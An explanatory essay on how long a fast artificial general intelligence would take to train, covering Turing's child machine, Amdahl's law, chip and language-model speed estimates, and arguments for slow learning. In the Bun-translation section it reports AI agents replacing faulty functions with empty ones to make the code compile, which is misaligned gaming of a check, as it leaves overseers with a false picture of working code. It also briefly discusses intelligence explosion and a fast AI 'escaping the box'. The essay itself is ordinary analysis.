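# Would a fast artificial general intelligence take long training and much human work to build?

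## The question and how speed enters it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can. Researchers and forecasters disagree about what it would take to build one. Some think people would have to raise and teach it slowly, much as they do a child. Others think a machine running far faster than a brain would finish its training in days or weeks and soon need little help from anyone. Any more capable successor would need training too, so the length of training helps determine how fast AI improves once AI systems do the research.

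Definitions of AGI differ in how much they require. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, collects the main ones. The charter of the AI company OpenAI defines AGI by performance at most economically valuable work. Surveys of experts tend to ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Some forecasters require a system that matches the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills. Forecasts vary widely with the definition used. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues report, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The definition also affects how much training is needed before the system is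 put to work, since a system that learns new skills as well as the best people do could learn some of them on the job.

### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing considered both halves of the dispute in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which proposed the imitation game, a test of whether an interrogator can tell a machine's typed answers from a person's. Turing (1950) thought a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to play the game well. Based on his own programming rate of a thousand digits a day, he estimated that about sixty workers labouring steadily for fifty years might do the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". The figures are consistent, since 3,000 worker-years at that rate, with no days off, would produce about 1.1 billion digits.

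Turing wanted a quicker method. He attributed the adult mind to its state at birth, its education and its other experience, and so proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and therefore easy to program. He assumed that the education would take an amount of work "much the same as for the human child". *Intelligent Machinery*, his earlier report for the National Physical Laboratory, had already treated the infant cortex as an unorganised machine that rewards and punishments could organise.

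In its context, the child machine was the option that required less work, though it is easy to read as a prediction that AGI will be slow and expensive. One upbringing, even a very attentive one, takes far less than 3,000 worker-years of labor.

Turing wrote that nobody should expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter has to teach one, see how well it learns, and then try another. He compared this to evolution but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness need not wait for a lucky mutation. He also noticed that a teacher can convey little by reward and punishment alone, so the machine would need language as well. If the pupil has no other channel, the information that reaches it cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every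 wrong guess, would be hit a great many times.

Turing wrote little about speed. He noted that parts of the computers of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he treated this advantage as a "margin of safety" against losses of speed elsewhere. He did not ask how it would affect the length of the machine's education, which is the question that begins the modern argument for fast training.

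### Research, training and labour

"AGI will be slow and labour-intensive to build" can be a claim about any of three quantities. Research time is the years people need to find a design and a training method that work. Training time is how long one run of that method takes by the clock. Human labour is the hours people put into research or training.

The time a project takes and the human labour it needs can be almost completely independent. Turing's hand-written program would take 3,000 worker-years whether sixty people spent fifty years on it or, if the work divides that neatly, six hundred people spent five. An unattended training run may last for months and need hardly any labour. The more than seventy-five years since Turing's paper are decent evidence about research time but have little bearing on training time, because a method that took decades to find may run in weeks. The comparison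 with a child also misleads about labour in one respect, because parents and teachers start again with every child, whereas the owner of a trained machine can copy it.

Research time does include training time, though, because Turing's search involves training candidate machines. If researchers had to educate ten of them one after another, at twenty years each, the search would take 200 years. If each education ran a thousand times faster, it would take 73 days. Some trials could run in parallel on separate machines, but a trial whose design depends on an earlier result has to wait for it. Such steps are serial, and adding machines does not shorten them.

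### What training consists of

In present-day AI, training sets a model's internal numbers, called weights, using data or trial and error. Inference is running the trained model to get answers or actions. Most systems keep their weights fixed during inference, so they don't retain what they work out. Continual learning is lasting learning after the main training, like the learning people do on the job.

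Reinforcement learning (RL) is the modern form of Turing's rewards and punishments. A model attempts a task, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Much of this practice takes place in training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. The automatic scorer replaces the teacher during practice. Turing allowed for this when he described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "(or some other criterion)". People still have to build the environment and choose the criterion.

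Engineers measure training computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) rightly criticizes the literature for confusing this amount with FLOP per second, the rate at which hardware works. Dividing the amount by the rate gives the training time, just as dividing distance by speed gives travel time. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Machines that sustain 10^18 FLOP per second would need about 116 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, and machines ten times as fast would need about 12 days.

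The amount of training a capability requires also depends on how much computation the model uses to answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, points out that an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at greater length or samples many answers. Developers can therefore move some of the computation from training to use.

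Sample efficiency, meaning how little data or practice a learner needs to acquire a skill, is separate from speed. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, distinguishes learning in little time from learning from few examples, and his example of Go shows why. He estimated that the various versions of AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, had trained for perhaps a year in total, while Lee had played professionally since 1995, a roughly twentyfold difference in time. AlphaGo learned by studying human games and playing against itself, and its shorter training time doesn't show that it learned more from each game than Lee did.

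A learner that needs many examples can still finish early if they are easy to copy or generate. But if each example is a trial that takes a day of real events, and the trials must run one after another, a machine that needs a thousand of them will wait 2.7 years however fast it thinks, while one that needs thirty will wait a month.

### The speed argument and Amdahl's correction

Wall-clock time is what an outside observer's clock measures. Subjective time is the time a human mind would need for the same amount of thinking or experience. The speed factor is subjective time divided by wall-clock time, so a system with a factor of 100 does a hundred hours of human thinking in one hour.

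The simple argument for fast training is that we can divide the time a person takes to reach adulthood, about twenty years, by the AI's speed factor. At a factor of 1,000, the twenty years become 7.3 days, and at 1,000,000 they become about 10.5 minutes. The real factor would depend on hardware and design, but even much smaller factors would shorten the twenty years to months.

The division works only if all twenty years are spent thinking, which the machine can speed up. Much of a childhood is spent waiting for people to answer, for a seed to come up, or for a dropped cup to reach the floor. A reader commenting on *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that even a superintelligent AI may have to act through physical processes that happen on human timescales.

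Computer engineers met the same difficulty in the 1960s. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against the hope that joining many processors together would bring very large gains. He observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions in ordinary production runs managed data, and that this "housekeeping" appeared to be sequential. He thought programmers might cut it by half but were unlikely to cut it to a third. The housekeeping alone would then limit the whole machine to five to seven times the sequential rate, no matter how many processors shared the rest of the work.

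His paper contains no equations. The usual formula appears in Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*: the running time is the serial part plus the parallel part divided by the number of processors. The same algebra serves for a fast learner, with the speed factor in place of the number of processors:

total time = W + C/s

Here W is the time tied to the outside world, C is the time spent computing, measured at human speed, and s is the speed factor. If 1 of the 20 years of upbringing is tied to the world, W is 1 and C is 19. A learner that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person would then need 1 + 0.019, or about 1.02 years, which is slightly less than 20 times faster overall. No speed brings the total below 1 year.

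| Part of the 20 years tied to the world (W) | Total at s = 10 | Total at s = 1,000 | Total at s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 7.3 days | 10.5 minutes |
| 0.1 year (36.5 days) | 2.09 years | 43.8 days | 36.5 days |
| 1 year | 2.9 years | 1.02 years | 1 year |
| 10 years | 11 years | 10.01 years | 10 years |

If W is one year, raising the speed factor s from 10 to 1,000 saves almost two years, and raising it from 1,000 to a million saves another week. Computing and waiting take equally long when s equals C divided by W, which is 19 in this example. Beyond that point, more speed can at most halve the total time. The difference between a thousandfold and a millionfold machine therefore matters to the length of this upbringing only if W is a few weeks or less.

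Gustafson's objection to Amdahl also applies here. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues ran three programs on 1,024 processors. Between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of the work was serial, so Amdahl's formula predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. They reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 because they had made the problem larger as they added processors. People who get a bigger computer generally give it a bigger problem and let it run for about as long as before, and most of the added work is parallel.

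The builders of a fast learner could do the same. Suppose they have two years, and the learner needs one of them for contact with the world. At a speedup factor of 1,000, it can fit a thousand subjective years of study into the other. That study cannot bring the total time below W, but the resulting system may be far more capable than a twenty-year-old. W itself may also shrink if the learner uses its extra thinking time to choose better experiments and learn more from each. How far thinking can replace contact with the world is an open question, which the formula cannot settle because it treats W and C as independent.

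### Why W matters more than s

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people call it fast or slow according to its length. The idea of a fast takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good's thesis of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restates it as follows: a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, and so on until the result vastly exceeds human intelligence. When the gains come from AI systems improving AI software, without more chips, this is called a software intelligence explosion. W counts again in each generation, so if each of ten successive versions needs a year of contact with the world before the next can begin, the series takes at least ten years, however fast the machines think. With a W of one week, it could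 take less than three months.

Part of W comes from physical processes, either experiments that have to run their course or events that have to happen before anyone can record them. The rest comes from human intervention, meaning any work by people that training waits for or depends on, such as design, repair, teaching, grading and review. Not all of this labour adds to W. People may spend thousands of hours writing exercises before a run begins without making the run any longer. But even a little labour can take up most of the training time if training has to stop for it. A pupil with a speed factor of 1,000 might have to stop once every subjective week while a teacher spends an hour checking its work. The week of study would take ten minutes and the check sixty. Over a twenty-year education, the studying would add up to about 7 days and the checking to 43, even with teachers working in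 shifts around the clock. In ordinary forty-hour weeks, the checks alone would take half a year.

Doubling the pupil's speed would save less than four days. Dropping half of the checks, or giving that half to an automatic scorer, would save three weeks, even with the teachers working in shifts. People who expect AGI to need a long upbringing can accept very high speed factors and keep their conclusion if they think W is large. According to Sotala, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard holds that knowledge requires interaction with the world and that interaction takes time. Sotala thinks that recorded material and self-play can supply much of the feedback instead, though he grants that a field like physics would probably need new experiments. The two could agree exactly on s and still differ by years on the total, because they disagree about the size of W and how much of it is human work that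 a machine could take over or do without.

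## How much faster than a person an AGI could run

Estimates of the speed factor range from less than a hundred to ten million, and much of the spread comes from differences in what people compare. Comparing the parts of a brain with the parts of a computer gives the largest numbers, while comparing words per second gives a few dozen. On one large programming job in 2026, the factor for a single AI agent may have been close to one.

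### Neurons and chips

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared brains with computer hardware. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor's clock ticks about 2 billion times a second, ten million times as often. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres per second. Light in an optical link travels at 300 million metres per second, 2.5 million times as fast.

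Bostrom calls a mind that does what a person does, only faster, a "speed superintelligence". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter in which he defines the term, notes that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. Some writers apply the signal ratio directly to thinking and conclude that a brain emulation, a working copy of a brain in software, could run two million times faster than a person.

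But these ratios compare single parts, and a thought takes many operations by many parts. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, cites the hundred-step rule from neuroscience. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a brain does in one second must take at most about a hundred steps in sequence. Billions of neurons can take part in each step, though. A chip has far fewer parts working at once, so it needs more steps to do the same work, and this uses up much of its advantage in clock speed.

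A present-day language model gives an idea of how many clock ticks an AGI might need. Such a model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Inference economics of language models*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) counts four large multiplications in each layer of a typical model, each of which has to wait for the one before. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 320 serial steps per token. If it writes 100 tokens a second, each step takes about 31 microseconds, or more than 60,000 ticks of a 2-gigahertz clock.

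The signal ratio also shrinks. Erdil estimates that passing data from one chip to the next takes about one microsecond, far longer than light needs to cover the distance. A nerve signal takes about 830 microseconds to cross ten centimetres of brain. By this comparison the machine is roughly 800 times faster, and its advantage shrinks further whenever many chips have to combine their results.

Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, starts from the ten-million ratio and allows generously for such losses. He argues that the brain's algorithm must be extremely parallel because it runs on such slow parts. So even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing the work, a simulated brain would still run at 100 times human speed.

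Byrnes gets a similar figure from the training of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. That training took about 10^23 FLOP in 14 days, or about 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second. He uses a median estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for a human brain, so the same hardware could run one brain at about 80 times human speed if the brain's algorithm divides among chips as well as AlphaStar's did.

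The main doubt about this estimate is whether the hardware could move data fast enough. AI Impacts compared brains and supercomputers by how many messages each can pass along its connections per second. On that measure, the best machines of 2015 could not quite run a brain in real time, let alone a hundred times faster. Byrnes replies that the measure assumes messages between random points, so nearly all must travel from chip to chip, whereas most connections in a brain are short. With 400 chips, each simulating a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres across, most signals would stay inside one chip. He estimates the traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower than the headline figure. He also warns that he is no expert on parallel computing, and two ways of estimating one of his inputs differed by a factor of 17.

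Byrnes thinks a factor of 100 may be too low, because engineers who understood the brain's algorithm would not need to simulate neurons. They could replace a thirty-neuron circuit that produces a steady rhythm with one line of code that computes a sine wave. This is plausible for simple circuits, but the estimate assumes that AGI will use a brain-like algorithm that nobody has found yet. Estimating the speed of language models takes less guesswork, because it depends on known hardware and people have measured it.

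### What limits a language model's speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token the chip must read the model's active weights from memory, meaning the weights that take part in producing that token. It must also do about two FLOP of arithmetic per weight. In Erdil's simplest model, reading and arithmetic overlap, so the slower of them sets the pace. For a single user that is nearly always the reading:

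time per token = size of the active weights / rate at which the chip reads memory

A model with 100 billion active weights of one byte each, running on a chip that reads 8 terabytes a second, needs at least 12.5 milliseconds per token, so it writes at most 80 tokens a second. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the weights, the limit rises to 640 tokens a second.

The eight chips have to combine their results after every multiplication, however, and this takes longer the more chips there are. In Erdil's rough formula the delay at each step is 2 microseconds times (√n − 1), where n is the number of chips. For a model of this size with 80 layers, it gives these speeds:

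| Chips | Reading weights, per token | Combining results, per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 ms | none | 80 |
| 8 | 1.6 ms | 1.2 ms | 366 |
| 12 | 1.0 ms | 1.6 ms | 382 |
| 64 | 0.2 ms | 4.5 ms | 214 |

Adding chips beyond about a dozen makes the model slower. Even an owner with unlimited money could not make it much faster without changing the chips, the connections between them or the model itself.

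Erdil finds that the delay between chips matters more than the rate at which they read memory. Doubling the reading rate alone shortens the time per token by about 20 per cent or less. Groq's chips read memory at up to 80 terabytes a second, 24 times the 3.3 of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. But in that year's data, Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia chips.

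With speculative decoding, a large model no longer needs one reading for each token. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one. The rejection rule gives each possible text exactly the same probability as if the large model had written it alone. Erdil found that large models accept 70 to 90 per cent of drafted tokens. At 80 per cent, the technique roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, at about the same cost per token. The limits of 80 and 640 tokens therefore apply only to a model without a drafter.

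Larger models are slower. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of weights. If a model with 8 billion weights runs at 400 tokens a second, the rule gives 135 for one with 70 billion and 56 for one with 405 billion, which is consistent with the best speeds on Nvidia hardware in 2024. If AGI required a model of the same kind but a hundred times larger, it would run at a tenth of the speed. Many recent models use only part of their weights for each token, which reduces the slowdown.

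Long tasks also slow a model down, because it has to keep reading a store of data about the text so far, called the key-value cache, which grows with the text. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 36 gigabytes, and without speculative decoding the chips must reread all of it for every new token. The weights take up 244 gigabytes, so when more than about seven users share the hardware, each with that much text, the chips have to read more cache than weights. An AGI that worked on a project for weeks would need a more compact memory, and some newer designs, such as that of DeepSeek-V3, already make the cache several times smaller.

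New chips have increased speed only gradually. Erdil estimates the maximum speed of a 70-billion-weight model at 105, 132 and 152 tokens a second across three generations of Nvidia hardware. At a fixed cost per token, speed rises by about 25 per cent per generation. If this continued, a tenfold gain from chips alone would take about ten generations. A new type of chip or a different model design could bring it sooner, and Erdil's analysis doesn't rule that out. But the millionfold speedups that people derive from clock rates are far beyond what this hardware can do with these models.

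### Speed against copies

Once a chip has read a set of weights, it can use them for many requests before reading the next set, so it can produce a token for each request in the reading time that one would need. In Erdil's simplest model, an H100 can serve about 300 requests at once before arithmetic starts to slow it down. The requests can all come from copies of the same AI, so the owner of a group of chips can choose between running a few fast copies and many slower ones.

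Running a model at top speed greatly reduces the number of copies the same chips can run. Erdil calculates that Llama 3.1 405B reaches its maximum of 122 tokens a second on 48 H100s that serve a single request. A provider who also cares about cost would run it at 61 tokens a second, with eight chips serving 58 requests at once. The same 48 chips could therefore run one copy at full speed or 348 copies at half speed. At Erdil's rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, a million tokens would cost about $219 at full speed and $1.31 at half speed. The last bit of speed is always expensive, so a provider could avoid most of the extra cost by settling for slightly less than the maximum.

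Whether one fast mind is worth hundreds of slower ones depends on the work. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Slower copies are better for work that divides cleanly, and they cost much less.

Yudkowsky thinks that people tend to overrate the number of minds relative to time. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than fifty thousand people, who chose their moves by majority vote. Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky says that the team played much better than its best individual members, but that thousands of brains together still could not match Kasparov. He concedes in a footnote that Kasparov could read the team's discussions, which weakens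 the example. AI copies would also have an advantage over the team, because every copy could be as skilled as the best.

### From words to finished work

Erdil's 2024 data include both measured and calculated speeds. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips served the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model at about 150 tokens a second and the 8-billion-weight model at about 400.

Comparing such a number with speech gives a speed factor. A hundred tokens are about 75 English words, and people speak about 150 words a minute, or 2.5 a second. A model that writes 100 tokens a second is thus about 30 times as fast as a person talking.

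The model does not necessarily work 30 times as fast. People do much of their thinking without words, and a programmer may consider a problem for an hour and then type three lines. Experts produce finished text much more slowly than people speak, so by that measure the model's lead would be larger than 30 times. But models also write out intermediate reasoning, false starts and checks that a person would skip or do silently, so many of their tokens add nothing to the result. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger, so it makes more sense to time a whole job.

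One large, publicly documented job is the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its developers had written most of it in the programming language Zig, and in May 2026 one of them had AI agents translate it into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

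Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and tried them on three files. He then ran about 50 automated workflows, up to four at a time, with 16 agents each. In a typical loop, one agent wrote or repaired code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. At its peak the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

Writing the code took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, an industry newsletter. None of the code worked at first, and the agents had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors, get the program to start and then make it pass its tests. Even if writing the code had taken no time, the project would have needed about nine days.

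Some of the delays were ordinary. Early on, agents working in the same folder undid one another's changes, and Sumner had to forbid the commands that caused this. He had left the server's disk at its default speed, so a single slow search could freeze all the agents for minutes. When he told them to make the code compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty ones until he changed the instructions.

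The project went about 33 times faster than Sumner's estimate for people, and nearly all of that gain came from running many copies at once. The individual agents do not seem to have been fast. Three engineers working 230 days each put in 690 working days, and 64 agents running for 11 days put in 704 agent-days. If all 64 ran throughout, each did roughly one engineer's working day of work every 24 hours, a speed factor of about a third when measured in hours. The true factor was higher, because 64 was the peak number and the log of changes has many quiet hours. But even if the agents were idle three-quarters of the time, it would be only about 1.3.

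In the same project, word output is a misleading measure of speed, because it gives a factor about ten times the one measured by work, however many agents were running. The 64 agents wrote 690 million tokens, or about 11 a second each, which is 3.4 times the speed of speech. The final change added about a million lines, so the agents wrote nearly 700 tokens for every line added. They also read more than a hundred tokens for each one they wrote.

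These figures depend on Sumner's guess about the three engineers. He has a stake in the result because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents ran on a then-unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5. The new Bun's existence is easier to check. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, searched the program file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new Bun. Sumner lists 19 known bugs that the translation introduced, all since fixed, and 128 older bugs that the new version fixes.

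Translating existing code is also close to ideal for many agents working at once. The old program specified exactly what the new one had to do. The work divided into 1,448 files, and the agents could test the result against a suite of more than a million checks without waiting for a person. Anthropic reports that individual developers there migrated ten more code packages within a month, the largest running to hundreds of thousands of lines. These migrations make it unlikely that Bun was a fluke, but they are the same sort of work at the same company. Someone who has to decide what a program should do, or whose experiment takes a week, would gain much less from 64 assistants.

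METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for each model, a measure of AI progress that often gets mistaken for speed. The horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a horizon of eight hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person eight hours, whether it needs ten minutes or ten days for each. With faster chips, the model would finish the same tasks sooner, but its horizon would stay the same unless the test had a time limit. The horizon does affect how useful speed is. A model that works 30 times as fast as a person but loses track of its task after the equivalent of an hour of human work needs new instructions every two minutes.

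### What extra speed is worth

Yudkowsky's case for speed begins with time, which he describes as "serial causal depth", the ability of events to happen one after another. Research needs time because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before somebody had discovered electricity. The chip maker Intel had not doubled its research staff to produce new generations of chips twice as fast, although it could have hired the researchers at some expense. Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected its largest gains from discoveries that have to wait for earlier ones.

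An ordinary processor of 2013 ran about 10^14 steps in a day. By comparison, if people had talked without a pause for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10^12 remarks. Each step is much simpler than a remark, and a machine may need a great many steps for a single thought. Yudkowsky expects that the first human-designed AGI will waste a large share of its steps, and that better algorithms could therefore make it think much faster on the same hardware.

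A fast AGI may still have to wait for slow instruments. Yudkowsky grants that doubling the thinking speed of every astronomer would mostly leave them "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Particle physics is also limited by its instruments, while theoretical mathematics depends almost entirely on how fast people think. For research in general, he argues that instruments are not the bottleneck, because most laboratories close at night and leave them idle while the researchers sleep.

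This is decent evidence that faster researchers would help, but only up to a point. Equipment that now runs eight hours a day could do three times as much work if it ran around the clock. It could not keep up with researchers who think a thousand times faster, unless they learned much more from each experiment or built faster instruments. Yudkowsky expects them to try both. He likens a fast AI to a civilisation shut in a box with a slow internet connection, putting all its effort into getting a better connection.

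In his main example of an escape from the box, he suggested that if protein structure prediction turned out to be a purely cognitive problem, molecular nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter". AlphaFold made accurate predictions for a large share of proteins in 2020, after training on structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, but nanotechnology of that kind has not followed. A superintelligence might have done more with the same result, but the example suggests that solving the thinking part of a problem can leave a lot of slow physical work to do.

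Yudkowsky does not expect hardware speed to be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion. He thinks better algorithms will matter more, partly because an AI can rewrite software much sooner than anyone can build a new chip factory. He does expect very fast thinking at some stage. In a joking footnote, he imagines an AI complaining that it waited twenty thousand subjective years for an order of proteins while four days passed outside. That is a speedup of about 1.8 million times, close to the old ratio of signal speeds.

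A mind can think faster without thinking better. Bostrom separates speed superintelligence from "quality superintelligence", which can do intellectual work that people cannot manage in practice. In an extreme example from Yudkowsky, a person who cannot understand linear algebra could in principle simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, given unlimited time and paper tape, and would still not understand linear algebra. In chess, Kasparov examined about two moves a second and IBM's computer Deep Blue examined many millions, but he was a serious opponent because he had good judgement about which moves to consider.

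Speed can improve quality somewhat, because a fast mind can try more approaches and check its work before a deadline. Extra attempts are valuable when a correct proof or a working program is easy to recognise, but they do little good when the mind cannot tell a good answer from a bad one or keeps making the same mistake.

More thought, however good, eventually stops improving a forecast. Sotala discusses the argument that this happens because errors accumulate. Small errors in the first measurements of the weather grow with every day of the forecast, and more thinking can't supply the missing measurements. He doubts that people are close to such limits in general, and cites a forecasting contest in which the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other contestants did 100 days ahead. Part of their method was to break a question into the conditions that would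 make the answer yes or no and judge each one. A faster thinker could examine more conditions in the same time, but would still need to know which ones mattered.

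## The argument that learning must take years

An AGI could think a thousand times faster than a person and still need decades of training if it had to learn as people do, by acting, seeing the result and adjusting. A fast learner can adjust sooner after seeing a result, but it still has to wait for the result. In the formula W + C/s, nearly all of the training time would fall under W, the time tied to the outside world.

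Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) make the fullest case for this view in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They entered a contest that asked how likely AGI was by 2043, and answered 0.4 per cent.

### Thirty years of practice

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask the reader to imagine a child who grows up strapped to a chair, watching films and hearing sounds but unable to move or talk to anyone. They doubt that any selection of recordings would let the child get up, speak and go to college. They argue that people learn almost everything important by doing it, with each attempt building on the last, and estimate that this takes 20 to 30 years for skilled work such as chemistry or law.

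Their main example is an AI chef who bakes a hundred soufflés one at a time and refines the technique after each. However fast the chef thinks, the baking takes as long as it would for a person. They also doubt that an AI would need fewer attempts. Humans mature more slowly than almost any other animal despite strong evolutionary pressure to do it faster, and the AI systems of 2023 needed many more examples than people do. So if researchers had human-like learners and the hardware to run them by 2043, trained AI chemists and lawyers would be ready around 2073.

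Allyn-Feuer and Sanders name three ways AIs might avoid years of learning. Developers could simulate the tasks and let AIs practise there. They could record people at work on a huge scale, perhaps with cameras and body sensors, and train on the recordings. Or many agents could practise in the real world at once and update a shared model. But many jobs are hard to simulate, people may not want to wear the sensors, and agents that share a flawed model will all make the same mistakes before the model improves. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 40 per cent chance that one of these methods, or some other, will work in time.

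The contest defined AGI very strictly. In their reading, AI would have to do nearly all valuable work, including manual work, at scale and for at most $25 an hour. An AI as intelligent as a person that advised governments and wrote good scientific papers wouldn't count if it cost too much to run. The 0.4 per cent also depends only partly on slow learning. It is the product of ten probabilities, and raising the 40 per cent to 100 would only bring it to 1 per cent. But the argument about chemists and lawyers is about intellectual work, so it would matter under a looser definition too.

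### How much of an education has to wait

People spend much of those thirty years asleep, on holiday or doing something else. Suppose a child learns for 12 hours a day until the age of five, then has 13 years of school (180 six-hour days a year) and nine years of university and professional training (230 eight-hour days a year). This 27-year education takes about 52,500 hours, which a machine learning at human speed without a break could complete in about six years. The total is probably too low, because it leaves out what older children learn outside school.

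Much of that time goes on reading, lectures and exercises, which a machine can do at its own pace. If these took up three-quarters of the six years, C would be 4.5 years and W would be 1.5. At a speed factor of 100, the total would be just over a year and a half. The owner could then copy the graduate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves say that copies of an AI with a chemistry degree could study every branch of chemistry at the same time.

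The share that has to wait depends on the skill:

| Skill | Source of feedback | Main limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The rules, which a computer can apply | Computing |
| Programming | Tests, which a computer can run | Mostly computing |
| Textbook law or chemistry | Written questions and answers | Mostly computing |
| Soufflés | An oven, after perhaps an hour | The number of rounds that must follow one another |
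| Driving | Roads, where some dangers are rare | Time and cars needed to meet them |
| A shop's rules for restocking shelves | A manager's explanation | The manager's time |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that some practice can run in parallel, as when a chef with twenty ovens tries twenty ratios of ingredients at once. They picture a skill as a tree of smaller skills. Many branches can be learned at the same time, but a long branch still takes a long time to learn.

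Their own example, making a hundred soufflés, takes a little over four days at an hour each. Ten ovens would cut this to ten hours, provided that ten rounds of ten teach as much as a hundred single attempts. To fill thirty years, a learner would need about 263,000 hour-long attempts in strict sequence, and it is hard to think of a profession that works like this.

The argument also fails when feedback is slower. A farmer sees one harvest a year, so thirty years of farming provide only thirty harvests to learn from. Someone who becomes an expert in that time must have learned most of the trade from other people, from books, or from things that happen much more often than harvests. An AI could use many of the same sources. I expect W to be large mainly for skills that nobody has recorded and nobody can simulate.

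### Copies that learn together

Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI could run at a hundred times human speed or more, and he does not expect its training to take decades. He expects developers to train it mainly on videos, books and virtual environments, all of which it could go through at high speed, and to add a little practice in the physical world at the end. People used to the physical world quickly learn to get around in a virtual one, and he thinks skills should transfer in the other direction too. The comparison favors his view a little, because designers build virtual worlds to suit habits that people already have.

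Byrnes also considered whether one model could gain what several copies had learned separately. Suppose ten copies of a model that resembles an eight-year-old's brain each spend an hour on a different activity, such as reading about trucks, watching a baking programme or building a virtual sandcastle. For his estimate, Byrnes assumed the worst case, in which no single model could then have everything that all ten learned.

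A commenter objected that biology gives no reason to assume this. Animals can't split and merge, so they would learn one experience at a time whether or not their learning algorithm required it. Today's neural networks do combine experiences. In each training step, the computer works out how a large batch of examples should change the weights and applies the combined change. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second, because many copies were playing at once.

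Larger batches can also reduce the number of steps that must run in sequence. The commenter cited an image-recognition network that needed 117,000 steps with small batches but only 3,000 when every step used the whole data set. Byrnes agreed that parallel experience helps, but he didn't know whether it would cut thirty subjective years to fifteen, five or two. Some things must be learned in order, such as multiplication before advanced algebra.

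Learning in that order takes subjective time, however, and a speed factor of 100 cuts the calendar time a hundredfold. Only a sequence of outside events adds to W. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects billions of human-like AIs that can copy and merge what they learn within a decade or two. If he is right, each profession's AIs will need to acquire long experience in the job only once.

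### Little data slowly, or much data quickly

Children learn language from far less material than models do. A comment on Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) estimates that an active speaker, such as a teacher, says about 10 million tokens a year. A child who heard that much every year would hear 200 million by age twenty. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many.

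The model can still finish first because it processes text much faster. If training takes 90 days, the model processes about 1.9 million tokens a second, while the child hears one every three seconds. The model needs 75,000 times as many tokens but processes them about 6 million times as fast, so it finishes in roughly an eightieth of the time.
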